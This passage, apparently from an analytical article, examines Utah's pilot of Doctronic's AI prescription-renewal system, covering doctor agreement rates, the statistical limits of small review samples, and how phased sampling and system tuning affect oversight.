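The department was responding to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which objected that every renewal requires a clinical decision and that the state hadn't consulted the board. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot's suspension. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval answers the objection for phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases.

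### The first five months of results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

- The system recommended 720 renewals. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65.
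- It escalated 280. Doctors considered about 193 of these escalations appropriate and 87 too cautious.

A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate. This measure is lenient because one approval is enough and nobody rechecked the 655 cases that the first doctor approved. A second review of those cases might have lowered the figure if the first doctor had approved some too quickly.

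The doctors worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in moving to the next phase, though the state has started an independent evaluation. After about three months, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status page said that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analyses used a published scale and rated the risk in reported disagreements as minor to moderate at most. The state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. *Healthcare AI*, the state's presentation to the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors can overlook the same problem, especially when both rely on information the system gathered.

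The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. If these rates held, even in phase three doctors would handle 280 escalated requests in every 1,000 and check another 36 to 72 renewals, so they would still see about a third of all requests.

### How much 250 patients can show

The early reviews can't rule out rare errors. If doctors found no serious error among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. After 1,250 patients with no serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or one patient in 420. These limits assume that the doctors notice every serious error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

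Sampling in phase three would also be slow to find rare errors. Suppose the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and made ten harmful mistakes. A 5% random sample would miss all ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample in about 35%. As in phase two, a patient might take the wrong medicine before a doctor saw the case. The scheme therefore depends on the system escalating difficult cases and on pharmacists noticing the mistakes it misses.

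It isn't clear how far the doctors' answers improve the system. The agreement provides for "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". But JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that Doctronic has said publicly it won't use patient data to train future models. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" in response to escalations that doctors considered too cautious. It might do so by changing rules or thresholds, without training on patients' records.

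The doctors' reviews can save time later even if the system learns nothing from them. Each review adds evidence about whether the system is safe, and enough evidence that it is safe would let the state require fewer reviews. Similarly, a support worker could approve the agent's first few hundred refunds before they go out, then check only a sample of small refunds while still approving large ones in advance.

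That kind of investment loses value when the system changes. If tuning removed all 87 unnecessary escalations without affecting the others, doctors in phase three would see about a quarter of requests instead of a third. But the change might also stop the system from escalating some cases that need a doctor, and the existing results came from the more cautious version. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable drugs. In commentary quoted by TechTarget, Stanford health-policy researcher Michelle Mello warns that companies may change a system substantially after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received. After each major change, doctors would have to review a new batch of decisions in advance to keep the evidence current.
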